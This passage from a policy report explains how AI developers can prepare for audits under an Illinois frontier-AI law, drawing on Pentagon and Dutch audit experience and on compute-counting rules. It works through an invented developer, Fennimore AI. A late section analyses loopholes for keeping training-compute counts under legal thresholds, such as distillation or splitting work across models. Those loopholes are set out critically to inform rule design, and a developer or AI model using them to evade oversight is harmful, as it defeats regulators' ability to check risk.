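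The same kind of omission appeared ten years later, when auditors of the fiscal year 2025 accounts found that the department had left out a whole pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter (Noury, 2025, *Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row*). The department could not show that the parts existed, that its records of them were complete, or what they were worth. Contractors manage much of that pool, which helps explain the omission.

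Completeness is probably the assertion an AI developer is most likely to get wrong, even though the developer has far fewer items to track than the Pentagon. The likely omissions, equivalent to the items in a suspense account, are jobs on rented or borrowed hardware, runs by a newly acquired company, and experiments charged to a general research budget. The developer should look for them in records that the training team doesn't control, such as cloud invoices and the cluster's own job history. A company with 30 large runs can check every one against those records, which the Pentagon could not do with all its transactions.

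Staff at a developer will feel some of the same pressure as the Pentagon's units, which declared themselves ready because they had a deadline and targets to meet. A unit that was wrong got a bad report, but a developer could break Illinois law if it publicly claims to have tested every model for catastrophic risk and that claim is materially false.

### How the Marine Corps passed

In October 2021 the Marine Corps replaced its old accounting system with one that other parts of the department already used. It then spent two years on a single audit cycle, during which auditors visited more than 70 sites and counted what was there, including some 24 million items of ammunition. It received a clean opinion for fiscal year 2023 and every year since. The auditors still reported material weaknesses in its controls, which would not have produced accurate statements without checks by a great many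 people.

Pete Sessions, who chairs the subcommittee that heard Khan's evidence, said this approach takes a lot of time and resources but is sustainable "at least for now", provided someone funds it (House Oversight Committee, *Sessions Opens Hearing on Examining the Progress and New Audit Approaches*, 2026).

In March 2026 the Pentagon adopted a similar strategy for the whole department. It had planned to repair each unit's controls so that auditors could rely on them. It now plans to gather evidence for the largest balances directly, using large samples and AI tools, and to merge 25 sets of financial statements into eight. An accounting firm will do the department-wide audit from fiscal year 2027 under the inspector general's oversight. Hurst said that modernising all the systems in two years was "not feasible" (Vincent, 2026, *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge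 on War Data Platform*). Material weaknesses will no longer be the main measure of progress.

Khan objects that the department would put off repairing important controls for at least two years. It might get its clean opinion in 2028 and then be unable to keep it, and in the meantime managers would still be making decisions with unreliable data. The inspector general also says that testing individual transactions adds cost and coordination work, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027*. But the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* records that Khan also told the subcommittee the old approach looked unlikely to meet the deadline. Of 22 individual audits for fiscal year 2025, 21 had shown no improvement. Given that record, the change seems reasonable for the Pentagon if it returns to the controls after 2028.

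An AI developer should be much more careful about copying the Marine Corps, which could make up for bad records by counting the ammunition still in its warehouse. Once a training run is over, there is nothing left to count, and if the logs are gone, the developer can only estimate the compute from the number of chips and the dates. Safety tests are a bit easier to check afterward, because a developer that saved the checkpoint can run them again. But the new results don't prove that anyone ran the tests before release or that the person who approved the release had seen the results.

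In Illinois, a developer that made an effort like the Pentagon's might be found in substantial compliance in a report that also described how weak its controls were.

Some manual checking still makes sense. A developer might have only a handful of runs near or above 10^26 operations, and it can assemble a full file on each by hand faster than it could automate the job. It can't do that for many thousands of test results and access logs, so there it has to rely on controls that work every day. The Pentagon now describes its plan as a hybrid that relies on controls where they exist and on direct testing elsewhere.

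### Many systems and no single owner

For fiscal year 2025, the inspector general's office blamed the disclaimer partly on old computer systems and partly on unsupported adjustments, which came to more than $850 billion in the last two quarters alone. An unsupported adjustment is a correction to the accounts made without documents to justify it. Large organisations make them when two systems disagree and staff have to close the accounts by a deadline.

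The Pentagon's answer is to copy the data into the War Data Platform and compare it there. Vincent reports feeds from 70 critical systems, while Reuters mentions 61 core ones. The Department of War says the platform's own controls have passed an outside examination. Copying data is quicker than replacing old software. It doesn't correct false entries, but a central platform is good at showing where two sources disagree.

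AI developers keep records in a job scheduler, several cloud accounts, experiment-tracking tools, spreadsheets, chat threads in which someone approved a release, and internal tools that only the engineer who wrote them understands. None of this runs on 50-year-old code, but developers replace these systems quickly. The Pentagon's oldest systems are still running, whereas a start-up that changed its tracking tool in 2026 may find in 2028 that it can no longer open the old records. Before retiring any system, the developer should export its history in a plain format and check that the export is readable.

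An AI company is just as likely to make unsupported adjustments. Suppose the scheduler recorded 1.08 × 10^26 operations for a run and the researchers' own log recorded 0.97 × 10^26. Someone decides that the scheduler counted a restarted job twice and enters the lower figure. That may well be correct, but the choice determines whether the law covers the run, so an auditor will want to know who made it, when, and on what evidence. A short note written that day would be enough to record this.

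The Pentagon also has trouble enforcing its rules. In a report published on 30 November 2026, the GAO found no document giving the comptroller, who sets financial policy, the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow it, according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers*. The services' heads report directly to the defence secretary. A financial oversight board had been inactive since September 2025. The joint task force the Pentagon set up in March can direct fixes across the department, which is an improvement, but its assigned duties don't include managing fraud risk.

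A developer could easily end up with the same arrangement. Research teams hold the training records, the infrastructure group holds the cluster logs, finance has the invoices and the safety team has the test results. A head of compliance who can only ask these groups for help is in the comptroller's position, and the Illinois auditor would have to report that. Small developers have a big advantage here because the chief executive can settle the matter with one instruction, and probably should before anyone starts collecting records.

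### What audits of government algorithms found

The closest public examples of how an auditor would treat a developer's model are audits of the algorithms that governments use, since financial audits offer little guidance on this. Some of the earliest are from the Netherlands. The Netherlands Court of Audit published an audit framework for algorithms in 2021 and applied it a year later in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The audit covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, ethics, and IT controls such as who can log in and who can change the code.

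Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six had problems that included poor control over the algorithm's performance and possible bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes are likely to happen. In most cases, the organisation had failed to do or record something it knew how to do.

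Later work found gaps at an earlier stage, when organisations list their AI systems. The GAO reported in December 2023 that 20 of 23 US federal agencies had declared about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on each use, and some inventories included things that were not AI. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Dutch auditors counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using, and only about 5% of the total appeared in the public register of algorithms.

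These bodies mostly bought or borrowed their AI. A company whose business is training models surely knows its main products, but it may be much less sure about an older model that an internal team still uses, a version that staff fine-tuned for one customer, or an unreleased model that writes code inside the company. The Illinois summaries of internal-use risk should cover some of these. A list of models in use, each with an owner, a hash and the date of its last risk assessment, would have prevented much of what the Dutch and American auditors found. Keeping one is good practice, though no law discussed here requires it in that form.

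The Dutch auditors wrote their own requirements and published them in advance, so a ministry could see the questions a year before anyone asked them. Developers in Illinois have no such list yet. Until someone writes one, the closest substitutes are the Dutch framework and the AI accountability framework that the GAO published in 2021, both of which are free. Both were written for public bodies, so they contain little about catastrophic risk, but their questions about data, access, monitoring and who is responsible apply to developers almost word for word.

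## Setting the scope and timetable of the preparation

Preparation starts with a list of everything an auditor could ask about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no standardised external audits of developers' frameworks, so a developer has no standard scope to copy and has to set its own. A good auditor will start by looking for things outside that scope.

From here on, this report uses an invented company, Fennimore AI, as its example. Fennimore has annual revenue of $700 million, with $460 million from its US company and $240 million from a European subsidiary. It owns one cluster of 24,000 chips and rents some cloud capacity. Its main model, Heron, came out in June 2026, and a rough estimate puts its training compute near 10^26 operations. Fennimore treats itself as a large frontier developer until someone has calculated the figure properly. Even if Heron falls just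 short of 10^26, the cluster could pass that total in about 48 days if each chip sustained 10^15 operations per second, so the next model will probably make Fennimore a large frontier developer anyway.

### The inventory

The person who compiles each list should check it against a record that somebody else keeps. The last column shows what Fennimore's first draft missed.

| What to list | Where to check it | What Fennimore missed |
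|---|---|---|
| Legal entities and affiliates | Company registers, tax filings | The European subsidiary, which takes the group past $500 million |
| Models and versions | Files in weight storage, staff access permissions | Heron Code, an internal coding assistant that staff fine-tuned from Heron |
| Training runs | The cluster's job history | Two abandoned attempts at Heron |
| Clusters and rented capacity | Suppliers' invoices | A cloud account that one team opened on a company card |
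| Evaluations | Job history, contractors' invoices | Biology tests whose raw answers only the contractor holds |
| Release decisions | Launch dates, customer accounts | A preview for three customers, a month before launch |
| Incidents | Security tickets, complaints, staff concerns | Near misses that engineers closed as routine faults |
| Public safety statements | Website archives, contracts, speeches | A conference talk that promised outside testing of every model |

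The list of entities is the most urgent, because developers must include it in the disclosure statement that Illinois requires from 1 January 2027. The statement must give every name the developer trades under, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contacts. The developer should also record which entity is responsible for each duty. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice.

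Internal models are easy to overlook because customers never see them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover systems throughout development and deployment, partly because a company may keep its most dangerous system for its own use. Heron Code also matters to Fennimore because its total includes Heron's compute plus the fine-tuning, so it could be above 10^26 even if Heron is slightly below. Versions that customers fine-tune belong on a separate list, since the Illinois definition counts modifications that the developer applies.

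The preview counts as a release because it would let three customers use Heron in their own products. The Illinois Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. Giving an outside laboratory access for testing would therefore not count.

Public statements take longer to collect than most companies expect. Anthropic keeps a public page that groups its voluntary commitments by topic and says that the schemes overlap considerably. A similar page would be a good start for any developer. Speeches and sales contracts need checking too, because the Illinois ban on misleading statements isn't limited to official documents. A company's practice can plainly differ from its promises. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*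 (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results.

The Department of Defense's method for assigning this work is worth copying. *The Commander's Audit Readiness Checklist* (2012) assigns each list to the office that runs the activity, contains only yes-or-no questions, and calls for a correction date beside every "no".

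### From commitments to evidence

Next, someone has to extract each commitment from the framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how twelve developers' frameworks have changed, provides rules that work well for this. A sentence is a commitment if the company is its subject and it uses a verb on the scale from "must" to "may". "We encrypt our weights" counts as a firm commitment, because the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice. Definitions, descriptions of risk and reports of past tests don't count. The earlier framework versions Zhu traced contained between 17 and 73 commitments each, so the whole table is a few weeks' work for a small team.

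Developers with more than one document have to search them all. When Anthropic revised its main safety policy to version 3.0, it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, and Zhu found that Anthropic did not mention the move in its explanation of the revision.

Here are four of Fennimore's rows. The commitments on testing during training and on internal use follow METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and does not present it as a recommendation.

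| Commitment | Assertion | Record that proves it | System holding it | Owner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We test every frontier model for biological and cyber capabilities before release | Completeness: no version went out untested | Test logs and release approval, both with the checkpoint's hash | Evaluation database, release tracker | Head of safety testing | The tracker holds product names, not hashes |
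| We run short capability tests each time training compute doubles | Occurrence: a test took place at each doubling | Running compute total, matched to test dates | Job scheduler, evaluation database | Head of training | Nobody worked out the total until Heron was finished |
| We assess the risks of internal use every three months | Completeness: the assessment covers every model staff use | Dated assessment, with the models and teams that had access | Access-control system, compliance files | Chief compliance officer | Heron Code is missing |
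| Two people approve any copying of unreleased weights | Occurrence: both approvals came before the copy | Storage log, matched to approvals | Weight storage, ticket system | Head of security | The system deletes its log after 90 days |

The owner should be a named person rather than a team, so that one person is responsible for explaining any missing log in March. Fennimore should fix the 90-day deletion on the day it finds it, because it loses another day of evidence for each day it waits. The other three gaps can wait a few weeks.

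METR's example uses the term "effective compute", which usually means operations adjusted for better algorithms. Fennimore dropped the word "effective" because two engineers could calculate that adjustment differently and disagree about when a test was due.

A written list of gaps carries a legal risk. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. Fennimore should do that review before it circulates the last column. But the Illinois auditor's right of access is broad, so a company shouldn't count on keeping its list private. Having the list, with dates for the repairs, is probably still better than letting the auditor discover the gaps.

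### Vague commitments

Many commitments are too loose to test as written. OpenAI's governance framework says the company "may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations at appropriate trigger points". Read literally, this would let OpenAI comply without ever running such an evaluation. But the same document also says that OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and an auditor could check that in an hour.

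Vague wording in a safety framework can lead to disputes over compliance. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had described the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report. Fortune reported that experts questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard again in July.

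OpenAI may well have been right about what it originally meant, but it published the clarification at the same time as the model the clarification excused. An auditor would give much more weight to an interpretation written months earlier by someone with no stake in the launch.

Fennimore therefore writes a short note for each vague row, explaining what the words mean, who decides doubtful cases and what record they keep. For example, "We consult outside experts where appropriate" becomes "the head of safety testing decides for each release whether to consult outside experts, and records the reason". The auditor can then check that a decision was made each time, but not whether it was wise. To get credit for more than that, the company has to change the published text. Firmer wording exposes it to penalties for breaking its own framework, so some rows will stay vague. Fennimore should mark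 those rows as untestable and not claim publicly to have complied with them.

### Frameworks that change during the year

If a framework changes during the period under audit, the auditor should judge each event against the text in force when it happened. Suppose Fennimore promises to test every new version of a model, releases a version in July and narrows the promise to "major" versions on 15 August. The July version still needed its tests. Each row of the table therefore needs start and end dates, and a changed commitment gets a new row while the old one stays.

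Zhu counts a change as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Illinois doesn't define a "material modification" of a framework, so these criteria are a reasonable test of whether a change needs the public justification due within 30 days. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" would count because the list sets the scope, but dropping an item introduced by "for example" wouldn't.

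Developers have explained their changes badly so far. Across eight revisions with a published explanation, Zhu found that a reader could not identify 64% of the material changes from the explanation alone. The figure falls to 30% if an explanation only has to mention the general type of commitment that changed. Explanations omitted 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. These numbers are fairly rough, because language models did much of the coding, no second person coded independently, and the models often disagreed about whether a change was fully or only partly announced. The gap between weakening and strengthening changes is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in seven of the eight revisions.

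Fennimore can remedy this with little effort by publishing a redline (a copy with every edit marked) and a list of the material changes, with the direction of each and the reason for it. It should also keep a hashed copy of everything it publishes. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a file with changed text under the same address or version label. An auditor who compared Fennimore's copies with a public web archive would soon notice such a change.

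### Models older than the records

Heron finished training before Fennimore kept a ledger. The Illinois Act does not exempt older models, and the framework must apply to all of the company's frontier models. However, a company must produce a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. On that wording, Heron needs no report until Fennimore substantially modifies it.

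Fennimore should reconstruct the missing records in a file labelled as a reconstruction. The worst response would be to write them as if someone had made them at the time. Each entry should give the date of the event, the date of the entry, the source of the figure and a range of error. Staff should record the compute total as an estimate from invoices and chip allocations, and any safety test they run now on the saved checkpoint as a 2027 test. Where nothing survives, staff should note that in the file. Management can then declare the ledger complete from a stated date, such as 1 April 2027, and describe everything before it as an estimate.

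Withdrawing some old models may be cheaper than documenting them. That won't work for Heron, which brings in most of Fennimore's revenue.

### A timetable for 2027

The Act sets no deadline for the first report, so a developer could hire its auditor in January 2028 and agree to start testing in the summer. Fennimore plans for the harder case, in which an auditor arrives in early 2028 and asks how the controls worked in the second half of 2027. Security auditors already distinguish between checking that a control is well designed on one date and checking that it worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

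The controls that run least often have to start first. A monthly check that begins in July has run six times by the end of the year. A quarterly comparison of the ledger with the cluster's job history has run three times if it starts in June, but only once if it starts in December. A yearly review of the framework runs once at best, and if it slips into 2028 the auditor will have no review to test.

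| Period | Work | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | File the Illinois disclosure statement; stop all automatic deletion of logs | Old logs are still there a month later |
| January to March 2027 | Complete the inventory; save every published version of the framework; fill in the commitment table | Every row has an owner and every gap has a date |
| April to June | Close gaps; rewrite vague commitments; start the ledger and its quarterly check; reconstruct Heron's file | Every control is running by 30 June |
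| July to September | Run the controls and leave their design alone; review the framework; shortlist auditors | A full quarter of evidence exists |
| October to December | Hold a mock audit in October, repair in November, retest in December | Every finding is closed or has a written explanation |
| January to March 2028 | Framework and audit duties begin; the auditor starts work | |

The yearly review should check whether Fennimore kept to the framework and whether it is still adequate. In METR's example, the developer would record each departure from the framework and the reason for it, and an auditor would want much the same list.

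If Fennimore releases nothing between July and December, its release approval procedure will produce no evidence, so it should put at least one minor version through the whole procedure in the autumn. A big launch is also a risk, because the people who own most of the rows will be busy with it. Fennimore expects its next model in October, so it should probably bring the mock audit forward to September and accept less evidence.

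October is also late to discover that a control doesn't work. If Fennimore repairs a control in November, it will have run for only two or three months when the auditor tests it, and the earlier failure will still be on record. The Pentagon's checklist warned commanders that they might need several cycles of inspection and training. Fennimore has time for one full cycle, so each owner should try out a few rows in the spring.

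### Everything at once, or the newest model first

Starting with the newest model is attractive because its logs still exist, the people who trained it still work at the company, and one complete file gives other teams a pattern to follow. A company that tries to document every model at once may still have thirty half-finished files in December.

An auditor checking whether records are complete will ask about the whole company, not only its newest model. While staff perfect the newest model's file, systems keep deleting older logs and contractors leave with the raw answers from their tests. The newest model also may not be the riskiest, especially if engineers have connected an older internal model to the company's own code.

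Fennimore should schedule the work by how much effort it takes. Stopping deletion and completing the inventory take little effort, so it should do both for the whole company straight away. Full files take much more, so it should start with Heron, because the legal position depends on it, then do Heron Code, and then build the next model's file while that model is still in training. Models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations should get one line each. If the plan falls behind, Fennimore should cut detail from those lines first.

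### What a smaller developer can leave out

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less can skip the commitment table and the mock audit, since the Illinois Act does not require it to have a framework or an audit. For its remaining duties, it should keep a list of training runs, an incident log and the evidence behind its published claims, and it should ban automatic deletion. One responsible person with a spreadsheet can handle most of this.

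A developer with annual revenue below $500 million should still track it, because passing that amount in one calendar year can make it a large developer on the following 1 January. It then has 90 days before its audit duty begins, which is enough time to hire an auditor but not to recover logs it deleted the year before. A developer that expects to pass the threshold within two years should therefore keep its records as if it already had.

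## Calculating training compute

Fennimore's rough estimate put Heron near 10^26 operations, too close to the threshold to tell whether Heron exceeds it. Two competent engineers could get totals on opposite sides of the threshold because they used different inputs or counted different activities. Choosing the inputs is mostly an engineering question, but deciding which activities to count is partly a legal one, and the US rules leave a lot of it open.

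The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. They describe two ways to calculate total training compute, one starting from the chips and the other from the model.

### Starting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in operations. N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results. If the cluster has more than one type of chip, H is an average weighted by the number of each type.

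Heron's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, used all 24,000 of Fennimore's chips for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieved 40% of it:

24,000 × 5,184,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 5.0 × 10^25 operations

At that rate the cluster needs about 121 days to reach 10^26 operations. The earlier figure of 48 days would hold only if every chip sustained 10^15 operations per second throughout, which chips don't do in practice.

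U is the hardest term to get right, because many monitoring tools use "utilisation" to mean the share of time in which a chip was running any program. A chip can score 95% on that measure while doing 40% of the arithmetic it is capable of, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. Putting 95% into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 for Heron's pre-training alone. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and copying that figure would add 1.2 × 10^25 to Heron's total. Fennimore should measure U for its own runs.

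Developers can also use the wrong value for H, the chip's peak speed. Chips typically do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so manufacturers quote a different peak speed for each. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so H has to be the peak speed at the precision used in the run. A developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit peak could report about half the real total.

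### Starting from the model

The architecture-based method multiplies the operations in one training step by the number of steps. Each step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions from a batch of data, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and for many of them there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes during training. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as much work, which adds four more operations and brings the total to six. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, uses the same reasoning.

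D has to count tokens again each time the model trains on them. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion and training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23. Using 61 billion for D would make the result 164 times too small.

Suppose Heron has 400 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 4.8 × 10^25, about 4% below the hardware figure. This agreement is useful evidence because the two calculations share no inputs, so anyone faking Heron's total would have to falsify the chip records and the training records consistently. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses this kind of cross-check as a way to verify a developer's declared total.

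The shortcut fails in several common situations, and a developer should check for each of them before relying on it.

Many recent models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters process each token. Epoch AI counts only the active experts. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token, P is 100 billion, and using the full trillion would overstate training compute tenfold.

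Long contexts cause an error in the other direction. A context is the stretch of text a model handles at once, and a standard transformer compares each token in it with the others. The shortcut 6 × P × D leaves out this work, which grows with the length of the context. As a fraction of 6 × P × D, the omitted work is roughly the context length divided by 12 times the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. For a width of 8,000, a context of 8,000 tokens adds about 8%, and one of 128,000 tokens adds about 133%. In the second case, the shortcut would miss more than half of the total unless the model used a form of comparison that takes less computation.

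The Commission deals with this in a footnote, but its test seems to be wrong. It compares a twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters, so any model with billions of parameters would pass. The footnote probably should have used the model's width instead of the number of parameters.

Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, compared with about 6 for training. A developer that used the training figure to calculate the compute for generating synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, would get three times the true amount.

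Recomputation can also make the two methods disagree. To save memory, developers often throw away intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Redoing all of them repeats the whole forward pass, so the chips perform up to eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Only the hardware method counts this extra work. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, which is reasonable because it saves memory without making the model more capable. But a developer that uses the hardware method then has to estimate how much of the total was recomputation and subtract it.

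### The EU's estimation rules

A developer should work from the official copy of the Commission's guidelines, since reposts are also online. The official download page uses a slightly different title, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (European Commission, 2025), and offers the text in all 24 EU languages. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the publication of guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the 2025 text. That could be a typing error or a new version, so it is worth checking the official page before relying on any detail below.

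The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, it wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data that was never used. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it builds a model by merging or averaging the parameters of other models, or starts from existing parameters, it also counts the compute used to produce those parameters.

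Providers may leave out:

- compute for synthetic data that anyone can access;
- safety tests and other evaluations;
- research that contributed only lessons for the staff, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one;
- the training of helper models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
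- recomputation.

A provider may use any method to estimate training compute, as long as it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions and uncertainties. The margin allows for uncertainty in the estimate, so a provider whose best estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can't subtract 30% and declare itself below the EU threshold of 10^25.

The estimate is due before the main pre-training run starts. If the planned total passes 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the total to two significant figures and explaining how it was calculated. If the planned total is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking it, because the Commission counts any later training by the same company toward the same model's total throughout the model's life. Fennimore planned 5 × 10^25 operations for Heron's pre-training alone. If it meant to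 sell Heron in Europe, as its revenue there suggests, it should have notified the Commission before the run began.

A separate one-third rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. They normally become the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model using 1 × 10^25 operations. If the original took 6 × 10^25, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25 and the company stays below it. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold. For a model that the Act classes as a systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, so the same company would be a provider. It should therefore ask the original developer for the original compute figure and keep the reply.

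The Commission expects few modifications to meet this test at present. Neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act has an equivalent test, which is partly why it is unclear in Illinois whose operations count when one company builds on another's model.

### What counts under each set of rules

The main industry guidance is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers. Following it is voluntary. The brief accepts both methods of calculation and, like the Commission, treats all precisions equally. In the table, "silent" means that the text does not address the activity.

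| Activity | Illinois Act (law) and FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU guidelines | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Silent |
| Private synthetic data | Silent | Counts, including discarded samples | Silent |
| Failed or abandoned runs | Silent | Excluded if staff only learned lessons from them | Excluded |
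| Training the larger model in distillation | Silent | Excluded | Silent |
| Merged models | Silent, though merging might be a "modification" | Count, with all their earlier training | Count if the developer trained the combination further |
| Recomputation | Silent | Excluded | Excluded |

Under the definition the Illinois General Assembly enacted, the quantity of computing power "shall include" the kinds of training it names and "other material modifications". If this list is complete, the computing power used to produce synthetic data doesn't count. But the list may only give examples, and the power used to produce a model's data may be part of what the model was "trained using". Nobody has tested either reading in court, so a developer that picks the convenient one takes a risk.

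The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has nearly the same wording but refers to "other substantial modification". It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Those changes may use no training compute, so the definition doesn't fit the counting rule. The bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to set criteria for such modifications, and those criteria might resolve the mismatch.

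A compute figure for reinforcement learning can also leave unclear which steps were counted. The model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the good ones. Writing the answers can take far more compute than adjusting the parameters, so a developer that counted only the adjustments could report a small fraction of the total. The Illinois wording covers "computing for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include both the writing and the adjustments.

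Fennimore abandoned two attempts to train Heron and reused nothing from either, so it can leave them out of the compute total but still list them in the ledger. If engineers had started the final run from a checkpoint saved ten days into one of those attempts, those ten days would count under the EU rules and add 8.3 × 10^24 operations.

### Heron's total

After pre-training, Heron's reinforcement learning took 3.2 × 10^25 operations, including those used to generate answers. Fennimore had also used a downloaded open-weight model with 400 billion parameters to generate synthetic data for pre-training. That model generated about 26 trillion tokens, of which staff kept the best 4 trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all 26 trillion took 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

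| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| Synthetic data | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

Heron's training compute is above 10^26 if synthetic data counts and below it otherwise. But if Fennimore counted only the 4 trillion synthetic tokens it kept, they would add 3 × 10^24, for a total of 8.5 × 10^25.

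With a 30% margin of error, even the lower estimate of 8.2 × 10^25 is uncertain, since the true value could be anywhere from 5.7 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26. A true value just 22% above the estimate would cross the 10^26 threshold. The margin doesn't matter in Europe, where Heron is far above 10^25 on any calculation. The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act specify no margin of error.

The higher figure is just as sensitive to small errors, because it is only 3% above the threshold. If the chips achieved 35% of their peak instead of 40%, the total including synthetic data would fall to 9.7 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and an approximation within that limit could move Heron below the threshold.

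Better measurement may not settle whether a model is over the threshold. Suppose Fennimore knows its pre-training figure to within 10%, reinforcement learning to within 20% and synthetic data to within 30%. If all three errors ran in the same direction, the full total would be off by 1.8 × 10^25, so it could be anything from 8.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. Even if every error were halved, Heron's range would still include the threshold.

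Fennimore should treat Heron as above the threshold, because wrongly doing so would create some extra paperwork, while wrongly treating it as below could mean missing a year of legal duties. Heron Code would then count as above the threshold too.

### Does narrow counting reward evasion?

Developers can lower their compute count by moving work into any category the count excludes. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use, and then distils it into a product using 4 × 10^25. If the larger model's training doesn't count, the product is well below 10^26 but could still have much of the larger model's ability. In Illinois this company would remain a frontier developer because it trained the larger model. But a second company that bought access to the larger model and trained its own product on that model's answers might not be a frontier developer.

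Other exclusions create similar loopholes. A company could train three specialist models with 4 × 10^25 operations each and send each question to the model best suited to it. Under the Forum's approach, these count as separate models because they were not trained together, so none reaches the threshold even though the product took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to build. Under the EU rules, a company could publish its synthetic data and stop counting the compute used to generate it, though its competitors would then have the data too.

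Excluding discarded branches is also harder to defend than excluding recomputation. When a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the Commission counts all 100, because the company needed all of them to find those ten. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the best, the same logic would suggest counting all ten. The Forum leaves out the other nine because the final model contains nothing from them, but it contains nothing from the rejected samples either.

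The argument for exclusions is that a count without them would be unworkable. The strictest rule would add up the compute behind everything in a model's ancestry, including the models that wrote its training data and the models that wrote theirs. No developer could complete that sum, because much of the text on the web now comes from AI systems that nobody can identify. A company that buys answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute trained it. The results would often make little sense. A small model that runs on a phone would count as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from a big one, and fifty such models from the same parent would each need their own transparency report. Counting every failed experiment would also penalise careful research.

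Erben and colleagues propose a middle position, which is to count by default all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates in a deployed model and allow specific exclusions under clear criteria. They worry about definitions because pre-training has become a less reliable guide to capability, as developers rely more on synthetic data and on models that do more computing while they answer. They admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier, so any fixed list of what counts is likely to go out of date.

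Inclusion by default seems right to me as a matter of policy design, but it doesn't solve distillation.

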